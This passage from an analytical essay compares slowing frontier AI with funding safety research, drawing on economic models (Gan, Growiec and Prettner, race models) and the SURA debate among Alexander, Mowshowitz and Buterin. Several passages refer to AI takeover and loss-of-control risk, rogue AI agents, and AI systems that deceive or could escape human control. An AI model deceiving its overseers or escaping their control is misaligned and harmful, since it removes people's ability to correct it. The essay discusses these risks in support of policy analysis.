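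The objection is harder to answer between countries. Gan simulated several domestic rules, assuming that a foreign rival keeps racing. With no rule, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. A cap on the monthly level of risk makes the leading country's own systems safer but raises the global chance to 97 per cent. Making researchers work with older models, which resembles Amodei's waiting period, raises it from 80 to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the rival, whose systems are less safe, catches up at that point.

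Other forms of restraint also lowered the risk in the same simulation. When the leader paused alone for 12 months and continued its safety research, the chance of catastrophe fell to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent when both countries paused. A rule that limited capability research to 5 per cent of the leader's computing power and reserved 25 per cent for safety reduced it to 41 per cent. These results assume that the danger ends once one country reaches the most advanced level, for instance because it can then protect everyone from the other's AI. If the rival's project continues instead, even a two-year pause by both countries leaves the chance at 79 per cent, compared with 7 per cent under that assumption.

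Gan also tested ways of holding the rival back. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, roughly what chip controls aim to do, gave the leader only 1.3 more months before the rival could catch up. Halving how fast the rival picked up the leader's discoveries gave 2.9 more months. He did not account for what each measure would cost or whether it could be done. Still, the comparison favours the security work Anthropic says it is doing during its delay, since a company can protect its own secrets without a treaty or a new law.

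## Models that compare the two routes

A year of delay is hard to compare with the cost of a thousand more safety researchers, because one is measured in time and the other in money. Economists have built several models that express both in one unit, usually the goods and services people would go without. The models' results differ mainly because of their assumptions about how well safety research works, how much weight to give the future, what rivals do and whether anyone can stop AI development.

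### Taking chips from customers or from research

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes the most direct comparison. He considers one AI company that, at what he calls full speed, uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. To do more safety research, the company has to take chips from one of the other two uses. Taking them from customers reduces the service customers get but delays no new system, while taking them from capability research delays every later system. This is close to the choice between investing in safety and slowing down, except that in Gan's model the chips go to safety research either way.

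The model covers 18 months, from the point where AI can do all software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Gan takes the length of this period, and a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI within the period, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Both figures are inputs to a scenario, not estimates, and he also runs the model with a 25 per cent chance. The study is a working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude for the algebra, code and editing, and says he checked all of it.

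The pace of capability research is

φ × (x × K)^ε

where K is the company's total computing power, x the share that goes to capability research, and φ the research ability of its best current model, which rises tenfold over the period. Gan sets ε at 1/2. Halving x therefore cuts the pace to 1/√2 of what it was, or about 71 per cent, and not to half. A company that did this throughout would need 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because the company's computing power doubles every six months, so it has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

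Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, since staff learn a lot from systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that safety research gets.

Suppose the company moves a quarter of its total computing power into safety research, raising safety's share from 5 to 30 per cent. On Gan's figures, its safety researchers then learn about 1.7 times as fast. Compared with a system built with no safety knowledge, the final system is about a fifth as dangerous if the company continues at full speed without this shift, about a fourteenth as dangerous if the extra chips come from customers, and about a twenty-seventh as dangerous if they come from capability research. The last figure is lowest because the researchers also have four more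 months to learn. But people spend those four months living with dangerous systems, which is the state risk that Bostrom described.

### What early safety work achieves

Gan looks for the plan with the lowest risk for a given loss to customers. His main limit on that loss is 11.5 per cent of the services the company would otherwise provide during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If capability research still gets half of the chips, this limit allows a steady safety share of 14.8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent.

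The company does better if it concentrates its safety work at the beginning. The best plan of this kind that Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing power going to safety research and returns to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent. Early safety work protects people throughout later development. Customers also lose less, because the company has fewer chips at that stage and its models are worse.

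In the scenario where the risk starts at 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. In both scenarios, the best plan he tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

Up to a point, this strongly supports the LessWrong commenter. Safety research without any slowdown removes nearly half the risk in the milder scenario and nearly a third in the worse one, at a modest cost. But a government could not accept a 51 per cent chance of losing control of AI, and the case for doing without a slowdown weakens when Gan tries to reduce the risk further.

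### When slowing becomes cheaper

Which source involves the smaller loss depends a good deal on what happens to the research chips after the 18 months, when capability research in the model is finished and its chips are free. If customers can use all of them, their share of the computing power rises to 95 per cent, and every month of delay postpones that rise. If customers can't use any more chips than before, their share stays at 45 per cent, and a delay only makes them wait longer for better models.

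Gan values services by the square root of the computing power behind them, so finishing improves services by

√(customers' share afterwards ÷ customers' share before) − 1

Under his steady plan, customers have 35.2 per cent of the computing power just before the end. Finishing then improves their services by 64 per cent if they can use all the freed chips, and by 13 per cent if their share is only 45 per cent. The break-even point is an improvement of 34 per cent, which customers get if they can use 63.5 per cent of the computing power. Customers are the better source of chips for safety if the improvement is larger than that, but some of the chips should come from capability research if it is smaller.

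Per chip, slowing capability research reduces the danger about 25 per cent more than taking chips from customers does, because it also gives researchers more time. Each percentage point of computing power taken from capability research delays the finish by about three days. Per unit of service that customers lose, slowing reduces the danger about a quarter less than taking chips from customers if customers can use all the freed chips, and about a third more if they can use none.

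The threshold also rises with the budget. These are the chances of catastrophe under the best plans Gan found, starting from 75 per cent:

| Share of services customers give up | Customers pay for everything | Research may slow too, and customers can use all freed chips | Research may slow too, and customers can use none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
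| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With the largest budget, safety research alone leaves a 30 per cent risk, and adding a slowdown of about five months can halve it. Customers have very little computing power left at that budget, so taking more from them is expensive, while the cost of slowing research doesn't rise in the same way. Once the budget passes about 30 per cent, taking additional chips from capability research costs less than taking them from customers, even if customers could use every chip freed by slowing research.

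Slowing also compares better when capability research uses most of the company's chips, because a small cut then causes little delay. At the main budget, the tipping point is a research share of 64 per cent. Anthropic's registration statement, a document for investors, implies that at least 62 per cent of its spending on computing power in 2025 did not go to serving paying customers, rising to at least 73 per cent in the first half of 2026. Those figures include spending on free users and on Anthropic's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

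Studies of how customers respond to the price of AI services give another reason to take the chips from research rather than from customers. They suggest that each additional unit is worth much less to customers than the one before. If so, customers who already get less than they want would lose a lot from a further cut. These are short-term estimates, though, and customers may find more uses for AI over time.

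So the finding that a slowdown adds almost nothing depends on baseline figures that don't fit the latest data very well. Gan draws the same conclusion, writing that, on Anthropic's 2026 accounts, extra computing power for safety should come from slowing capability work.

### What Gan's comparison takes for granted

Gan couldn't measure how productive safety research is, so he chose a productivity that matched another judgement in the AI Futures Project's example, that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The value of delay is therefore partly an assumption of the model, and anyone who doubts that a year's pause would achieve so much has reason to doubt the other figures too.

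If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing no longer reduces danger more than taking chips from customers does, because people spend longer with dangerous systems while researchers learn little. If researchers learned nothing, moving chips from capability to safety research would raise the risk. This is a stronger version of the commenter's premise that delay produces no safety by itself.

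Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because an expert-level AI that is still under control can help align its successors. When he let the danger continue past that point, a steady plan on the main budget left the chance of catastrophe above 99 per cent. The choice between customers and research hardly changed, but it no longer made much difference.

The results also depend on whether safety research makes AI more capable. A regulator might have to fix the shares of computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. In Gan's tests, not knowing this barely raised the risk at the main budget if safety research had no effect on capability. If it also made AI more capable, the risk could end up 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Development would be faster than expected and customers would lose less, so the regulator could have required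 more safety research within the same budget.

Nobody outside the companies could currently enforce such shares. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety comes from best-effort labels covering one week. September's White House accord sets aside no computing power for safety research.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a regulator could keep both a promise to the public that the danger will stay below about 1 per cent a month and a promise to the industry that no system will arrive more than a year late in the same scenario.

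1. With no safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous for the limit. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times.
2. If every chip in the company worked on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The whole task would take at least 17.2 months.
3. Development may last 30 months at most, which is the original 18 plus a year.
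4. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the task takes more than 30 months, and no plan can keep both promises.

One plan comes within 21 per cent of that minimum. The company puts all its chips into safety research for up to a year, then develops its systems on the original schedule, shifted by that delay. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so after a full year's delay it can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If it uses all the spare chips for safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work.

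Under this version, customers get no service for the first two years and lose 13 per cent of the services they would otherwise receive over five years. The early safety work that brought the risk down to 51 per cent reduced those services by less than 0.4 per cent. Getting from 51 to 8 per cent therefore requires a long delay and roughly 35 times as much lost service. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose the least under a plan of this kind when it starts with 7.5 months of safety work, and the loss is then 4.1 per cent.

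No private company could easily do this. Gan assumes that the company's computing power keeps doubling every six months regardless, but customers help pay for the chips. A company with no customers for two years would need a government or very patient investors to fund its chip purchases. The plan is useful mainly because it shows how much a slowdown and safety research together could reduce the risk.

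### How much safety is worth

Gan limits what customers may lose and then minimizes the risk, so he doesn't have to estimate how bad a catastrophe would be. Other economists put a price on the risk. In 2025 Charles Jones of Stanford University asked how much society should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI.

One simple approach to that question starts with what people pay to avoid small risks of death. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that price, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth over $100,000 per person, which is more than an average American earns in a year. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would raise the figure. It also doesn't show whether any amount of spending could remove the risk. According to Gan, Jones ends the paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety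 research. Such a tax would probably also slow capability research a little by making chips more expensive.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to build transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. With it, growth could reach 30 per cent, unless the AI causes human extinction. They write the chance of that disaster as

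p1 × p2 × (p3 + (1 − p3) × p4)

where p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given period, p2 the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, p3 the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p4 the chance that good goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If each is 50 per cent, the total is about 19 per cent.

Slowing AI mainly lowers p1, while safety research mainly lowers p3 and p4. In this example, halving p1 lowers the total to about 9 per cent, and halving both p3 and p4 lowers it to about 11 per cent. The two routes would be almost equally valuable if these halvings were equally difficult. However, a slowdown that only delays AI's arrival until after the period ends does not remove the danger.

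How much risk the planner accepts depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, doubling consumption always adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. Above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed, so growth can't make up for much risk of extinction. With 30 per cent growth and well-being discounted by 3 per cent a year, Growiec and Prettner get these limits:

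| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after the takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

They prefer a value of 1.5, which is in line with most studies of how people behave. At that value, the planner builds transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. Altman, Amodei and Musk have all put the risk at roughly 10 to 25 per cent, so on this calculation their companies should stop.

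But the 0.28 per cent limit depends heavily on the minimum level of consumption, at which the model assumes life is worth nothing. The published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would be one dollar a year for someone who consumes $47,000. At that level, people are already so close to the ceiling of well-being that growth can add almost nothing. If people consume 100 times the minimum instead, the same formulas give an acceptable risk of about 6 per cent, which is about 20 times the published limit but still below the figures those company leaders have given.

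### Paying when nobody can stop

Growiec and Prettner also consider a world in which nobody can halt AI development and the planner can only pay to make it safer. They use a risk aversion of 1 here because at higher values the planner would give up nearly everything. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction as soon as AI takes over and, if people survive that, another 1 per cent chance 50 years later. To remove both risks, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever. With 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, the planner would give up 25 per cent.

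The world consumes roughly $80 trillion of goods and services a year, so 10 per cent is about $8 trillion, thousands of times what anybody spends on AI safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity is investing far too little in safety research, and they are probably right. But the $8 trillion is the most the planner would pay to remove all of the risk, not a research budget, and Growiec and Prettner don't model how much risk each dollar of research removes. As the difficulties with mentors and salaries showed, a field of a few thousand people could not use even a hundredth of that sum well.

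The same willingness to pay also supports a slowdown. People who would give up a tenth of their consumption to be safe from AI should accept a delay that costs them less and makes them equally safe. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't favour safety research over slowing.

### Whether faster growth is safer

Growiec and Prettner's planner either builds transformative AI or never does. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell study how fast technology should advance, in work that began with Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth*. In one version, which Growiec and Prettner describe, the danger in any year is

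a constant × C^ε × x^β

where C is consumption and x the fraction of output that people consume instead of using it to reduce risk. If ε is 1 and β is 2, the danger doubles when consumption doubles, unless people cut x by 29 per cent. For humanity to survive in the long run, x has to fall towards zero fast enough, because even a small danger adds up if it never goes away.

Richer people have more reason to give up consumption for safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The danger may therefore rise as technology advances and then fall as people spend more on safety. If so, faster progress could reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous stage. Suppose that stage carries a 0.2 per cent risk each year and lasts a century at the usual rate of progress. The total risk is about 18 per cent, but getting through the stage in 50 years would reduce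 it to under 10 per cent.

This argument is weaker against slowing AI than it may seem. It applies when staying at the current level of technology is dangerous, but fails if most of the danger comes from making each new advance. It also requires people to choose to spend more on safety as they get richer, which competing companies and countries may not do. As Gan points out, Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity whose growth can only be sped up or slowed down, which leaves out differential technological development.

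The economist Matt Clancy asked a similar question about science as a whole in a 2023 report on its returns. He compared an ordinary year of research with a one-year pause, weighing better health and higher incomes against the earlier arrival of dangerous biotechnology. The answer depended heavily on whose forecasts of disaster he used. Pausing all science would give up far more than pausing frontier AI, so his comparison is a poor guide to how much an AI pause would give up.

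In these models, a higher discount rate can make a planner either more or less willing to risk extinction. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and 30 per cent growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts certain extinction only if it is at least 613 years away at a discount rate of 1 per cent, or 118 years away at 5 per cent. Patience therefore makes the planner more cautious about a distant disaster. When the danger is immediate and risk aversion is 1, patience makes the planner less cautious. The patient planner accepts a 69 per cent chance of extinction and the impatient one 34 per cent, because the patient one cares more about the centuries of growth that follow if all goes well. Discounting hardly affects Gan's comparison, since a rate of 3 per cent a year makes little difference over 18 months.

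### Companies that choose for themselves

A planner or regulator can carry out the best plan once it is found, but competing companies may not want to. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A company that puts more into speed is more likely to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of human-level generality. Putting more into safety makes a disaster less likely but delays the company.

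Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives. A company can expect to gain from building AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, companies race even though each can expect to be worse off if it succeeds.

In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A grant that a company can spend as it likes is therefore an unreliable way to improve safety, as Jensen and colleagues also found in their race model. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can help under some conditions. Limits on resources are a form of slowdown, and a cautious public developer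 is a form of safety investment, so the model doesn't clearly favour either route.

Competition can sometimes slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe a case where companies hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. That case seems less relevant to frontier AI at the moment, because the leading companies are only months apart and none of them wants to go second.

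*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In its model, safety improves at a fixed speed, and a disaster that ruins both companies becomes possible once capability gets ahead of safety. Two evenly matched companies will both pause if capability is only a little ahead, but they will race if it is far ahead, probably because safety would take so long to catch up that a pause would cost more profit than it protects.

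In this model, safety research helps by keeping the gap small enough for companies to pause, but it can't guarantee that they will. Even if safety improved almost as fast as companies can develop AI at full speed, a race would still be possible, because each company may race if it expects the other to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses this line of research, adds that a slower pace is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their systems can do. That is a good reason to pay for independent testing, whichever route one prefers.

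### The assumptions side by side

| Model | Can development stop? | What does safety work achieve? | Who are the rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | It can be up to a year late | A year's pause at the start cuts the risk from 75 to 40 per cent | A fixed deadline stands in for them |
| Growiec and Prettner | Yes in one calculation, no in the other | Payment removes all of the risk | There are none |
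| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Companies choose their own speed | It lowers the risk but slows the company | Other companies |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Either company can pause | Safety improves at a fixed speed | One other company |

Whether stopping is possible makes the largest difference. In Gan's milder scenario, early safety work reduces the risk to 14 per cent. That is about 50 times the highest risk Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept in their preferred case, and more than twice the limit even if people consume only 100 times the minimum. A planner who could stop AI for good would therefore reject the plan that Gan's regulator chooses. Gan's regulator cannot stop AI, because the company must finish within 30 months.

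Gan never tested a lasting international halt, so his finding that slowing adds less than a percentage point deserves little weight from anyone who thinks such a halt is achievable. It deserves more if a few months is the longest delay anyone could get, although a few months helped a great deal with his larger budgets.

Better data could settle some of the other disagreements. Companies could publish how much of their computing power goes to research, and economists could measure what customers would lose if they had less of it. The productivity of safety research is much harder to measure. Amodei thinks safety researchers achieve much more with today's models than they could with earlier ones. Gan finds this encouraging, but points out that a regulator would need a number, which would require showing how much a particular piece of safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Chen and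 colleagues were able to measure how far their automated researchers reduced deception on a set of benchmarks, but nobody knows how much safer that makes a system that could escape human control.

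## Whether the two routes must compete

The LessWrong commenter wanted society to invest in safety research instead of slowing AI, as if it had to choose. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* responds to the opposite objection. An earlier open letter by the same people had asked for alignment funding, and a reader replied that stopping dangerous AI was a better thing to focus on. The post argues that the two goals hardly conflict and that people worried about AI can pursue both. It calls this answer boring and says it is unlikely to convince anyone who thinks a pause matters far more and that asking for research money distracts from it.

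### What each route uses up

Passing a law to slow AI research takes votes and public attention, which are of little direct use to a safety researcher. In the autumn of 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted figures from the pollster David Shor, who found that 64 per cent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but that voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues. A campaign that moves AI up the list takes nothing from safety research, because hardly any of those voters would otherwise have become safety researchers. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew at most a couple of hundred people, and Transformer argued that the movement needed a much broader base. The movement could recruit nurses and teachers without drawing scientists away from laboratories.

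The two routes do compete for the time of a few experts. Nate Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but at a recent Washington meeting planned with one representative, about six members of Congress came and asked how much time they had and what they should do. The heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test AI systems, testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. They could have spent those hours on testing, but a lobbyist could not easily have replaced them, because their testimony was valuable for what they had learned from testing. So research can also strengthen the case for a law.

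Money is easier to account for, because a donor can't give the same dollar to both a campaign and a laboratory. Computing power is similar, and Gan's results suggest that a company with a large safety budget should take part of that budget from capability research.

Political goodwill is harder to measure. Anthropic pays for a lot of safety research and also lobbies on the laws that would bind it. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that the company had been showing around Congress. He considers it similar to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. A researcher who relies on Anthropic for access to unreleased models has a reason not to criticize such a draft in public, though nobody knows how many researchers keep quiet for that reason.

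### Complements on a fixed budget

Under the rule that progress equals time multiplied by the square root of the number of researchers, the two routes help each other. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and 400 people work on alignment. Progress is then 5 × 20, or 100 points. A donor has $600 million. Each $1 million permanently adds one researcher to the field, and each $200 million spent on campaigning delays dangerous AI by a year on average. Both prices are invented, and the second could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

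| What the donor pays for | Cost | Years | Researchers | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 5 | 400 | 100 |
| Researchers only | $600 million | 5 | 1,000 | 158 |
| Delay only | $600 million | 8 | 400 | 160 |
| Half on each | $600 million | 6.5 | 700 | 172 |
| Both in full | $1,200 million | 8 | 1,000 | 253 |

Separately, the researchers add 58 points and the delay adds 60. Together they add 153 rather than 118, because 1,000 people get more done in three extra years than 400 do. But funding both in full would cost $1,200 million, which the donor doesn't have, so every dollar spent on researchers leaves one less for delay. With $600 million, an even split does better than spending everything on either route.

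A small donor should fund only researchers, because at the start $1 million adds 0.125 points if it pays for a researcher and 0.1 points if it goes to the campaign. This holds for the first $100 million. Once the field has 500 people, the two are equally good, and further money should go to both. At these prices, the commenter is right about the next grant but wrong about where a very large sum should go. If a year of delay cost more than $400 million, the whole $600 million should go to researchers, and if it cost less than $40 million, all of it should go to delay.

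The balance also depends on how much time is left. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz describes how people shortened their forecasts after a METR report on how fast AI is accelerating its own development. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, now sees a material risk of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks people have revised their forecasts too much, but he takes the possibility seriously. If one year remains, an extra month raises safety progress by 8 per cent. Funders would need about 70 more researchers who could start immediately to match that. With five years left, they would need only about 13. Short timelines therefore make a given delay more valuable relative to recruitment, but they also leave less time to pass a law.

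Slowing also helps safety work in a way the formula leaves out. As Rodriguez points out, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Under such a policy, a rule that holds back a careless rival also helps keep a more careful company's safety measures in force.

### The alliance with AI companies

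Advocates of safety research have often avoided campaigning against AI companies because those companies employ so many safety researchers. In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the situation to a world where Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to the same "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the largest safety teams, and they gave those teams good funding and access to their latest models. If safety advocates campaigned against the companies, they might lose all of that.

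They might also lose recruits. Alexander thought most AI researchers outside the safety field were neutral or friendly towards it, but might come to see it as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. A campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those that cared about criticism. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044, though he admitted he had made up the dates. If the choice were really between 2030 and 2060, he wrote, the thirty extra years might change alignment so much that even sceptics would pay attention.

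The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many alignment researchers a campaign can drive away before it does more harm than good. A campaign that adds a year to the five that remain increases total progress unless it drives away nearly a third of them. One that adds only a month reduces total progress if it drives away more than about 13 of the 400. Alexander's worry is therefore reasonable about a loud campaign with little chance of changing anything, but much less so about one that might win a substantial delay.

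Events have since weakened the fear that talk of slowing would turn AI researchers against safety. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier laboratories asked for tools to pace AI, and Amodei himself called for a slowdown. But they were asking for cooperation, whereas Alexander warned against a hostile campaign, and nobody has yet tried one large enough to test his prediction.

Climate activists fought oil companies, but Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, also credits them with getting money into renewable energy. He doubts that campaigners could do the same for alignment, because its progress is harder to measure and it is less short of funding. He also worries about how campaigning for a pause affects the culture and judgement of the people involved. He doesn't want them to stop, but he thinks campaigning may not have good effects on both unless they work at it.

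The alliance has also had drawbacks for people who want AI to arrive later. According to Alexander, people worried about AI safety helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic had by then raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that take AI risk seriously, because its concern for safety persuaded them. The $580 million is more than ten times the upper end of Ord's estimate of what the world spent on reducing AI risk in 2020. Some of the money went to safety research, but it also helped to create another frontier developer.

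Amodei's defence is that a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also encourages others to race. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. That seems right, unless most of the best candidates insist on working for the leader.

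### Stopping alone

Alexander returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026 with an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and it has three parts in the definition Mowshowitz quotes in his reply. AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who share that concern should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment. A country that recognizes the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others keep going.

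Alexander compares Plan A, a global pause, with Plan C, which applies if there isn't one. Under Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the companies most concerned with alignment first widen their lead over the others. Just before AI becomes dangerously powerful, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, then release it at the last moment before a less careful rival catches up. As Mowshowitz reads him, Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks that it will probably fail, and that SURA would then have weakened the companies Plan C depends on.

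Let q be the chance of a global pause, a the chance of surviving with one, and c the chance of surviving without one. The overall chance of survival is

q × a + (1 − q) × c

If q is 20 per cent, a is 90 per cent and c is 60 per cent, the total is 66 per cent. If a campaign for unilateral stops raises q to 25 per cent but lowers c to 58 per cent, the total stays the same. For somebody who thinks c starts at only 20 per cent, the same campaign is worthwhile unless it lowers c to about 15 per cent or less. These figures are only illustrative, but they help to explain why people who expect alignment to fail in a race are readier to support SURA.

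Alexander is fairly optimistic about Plan C. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent but thinks a really good version of the plan would have a better than 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. Mowshowitz is less certain than either. He thinks a series of temporary fixes might last until AI systems can do the alignment research themselves, but doubts that the laboratories would do this competently. OpenAI's release of Astra supports his doubt.

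Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well not happen, that people should prepare for that, and that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it completely. But he doesn't think this shows that one more resignation or public call to stop does damage. He expects reasonable versions to help both plans, partly because raising the alarm pushes companies to take alignment more seriously. He also denies that SURA has become the consensus among people worried about AI, and rejects the excuse that somebody else would build the dangerous system anyway.

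His distinction between a whole strategy and one more step is the best part of the reply. Alexander would probably be right if every careful company closed tomorrow and the careless ones continued, but that case is a poor guide to what happens when one engineer leaves a company with thousands of staff.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. Alexander used to urge people to rely on methods such as honest debate, which work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Buterin considers Plan C the opposite of that ideal. He argues that in practice it amounts to the same thing as nationalist calls for America to win, since in both cases people who believe they are the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys. If every company reasoned this way, they would all race, including those that were wrong to think they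 were the good guys.

In a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander answered that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might not agree to one. This is consistent with what he wrote in March in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, where he called protesters' request that companies promise a mutual pause reasonable, but so unlikely to succeed that the protests would mainly raise awareness. He wants both a slowdown and safety research, so he isn't defending the LessWrong commenter's position. He objects to one kind of slowdown because he thinks it would harm the research.

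### What a resignation removes

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", and his posts drew more than 100 million views. Accounts of his job differ. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* describes him as a researcher in pretraining. Pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, is capability research. But according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, he had worked on AI safety at both companies.

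If Coxon worked on capabilities, the loss of his labour hardly matters, since an average capability researcher who stays away for ten years delays AI by about 53 minutes. But if the publicity raised the chance of a one-month pause by one percentage point, it added an expected delay of about seven hours, eight times as much.

Some evidence suggests that Coxon's resignation had an effect. Shor found that AI had gained as much prominence among voters in about a week as in the previous year, and Mowshowitz calls the resignation a tipping point. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* notes that Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed that AI needed to slow down soon after Coxon left. But the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people, and nobody can tell how much of the change would have happened without the resignation. Later resignations will probably attract less attention unless the person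 who leaves is better known or reveals something new.

Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google some weeks later. His team at Google DeepMind was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Google can replace him, though it may take a while to find someone who knows the design as well. Any delay to the chips would affect every project that was going to use them, so losing him may matter more than losing an average researcher. Even so, his departure is unlikely to delay AI progress by more than a few hours.

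When safety staff quit, their research is lost, and a campaign for slowing has to make up for it. If one of 400 alignment researchers resigns five years before dangerous AI is expected and does no more safety work, the square-root rule implies that the resignation must delay dangerous AI by a little over two days to compensate. A very public resignation might do that, but most would not. The loss is smaller if the researcher joins an independent testing group, though few outsiders can study unreleased models.

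Someone who leaves also loses a say in how the company divides its resources. Alexander, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that AI companies already have alignment teams and presumably hold budget meetings about them, so persuading them to spend more on safety would take nothing unusual. The fate of OpenAI's Superalignment team is a reason not to rely on this.

Safety staff can sometimes warn publicly about AI risk without leaving their companies. Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than one in ten. But Mowshowitz reports that companies discourage current employees from discussing such risks, mostly through cultural pressure, and that some employees, particularly at Anthropic, lack permission to speak.

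SURA's demand that every worried employee quit is therefore much more reasonable for capability staff than for safety staff. A capability researcher who resigns slows AI slightly even if nobody notices. A safety researcher usually needs a further reason to quit, such as a better safety job elsewhere or evidence that the company ignores its safety team's findings.

### Measures that do both

A company can slow capability research and expand safety research by moving people from one to the other. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that this makes a unilateral pause much better than the version Alexander attacks. In his version, a frontier company would stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, on terms that suit its existing teams. It would move staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and would resume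 training if its rivals didn't follow.

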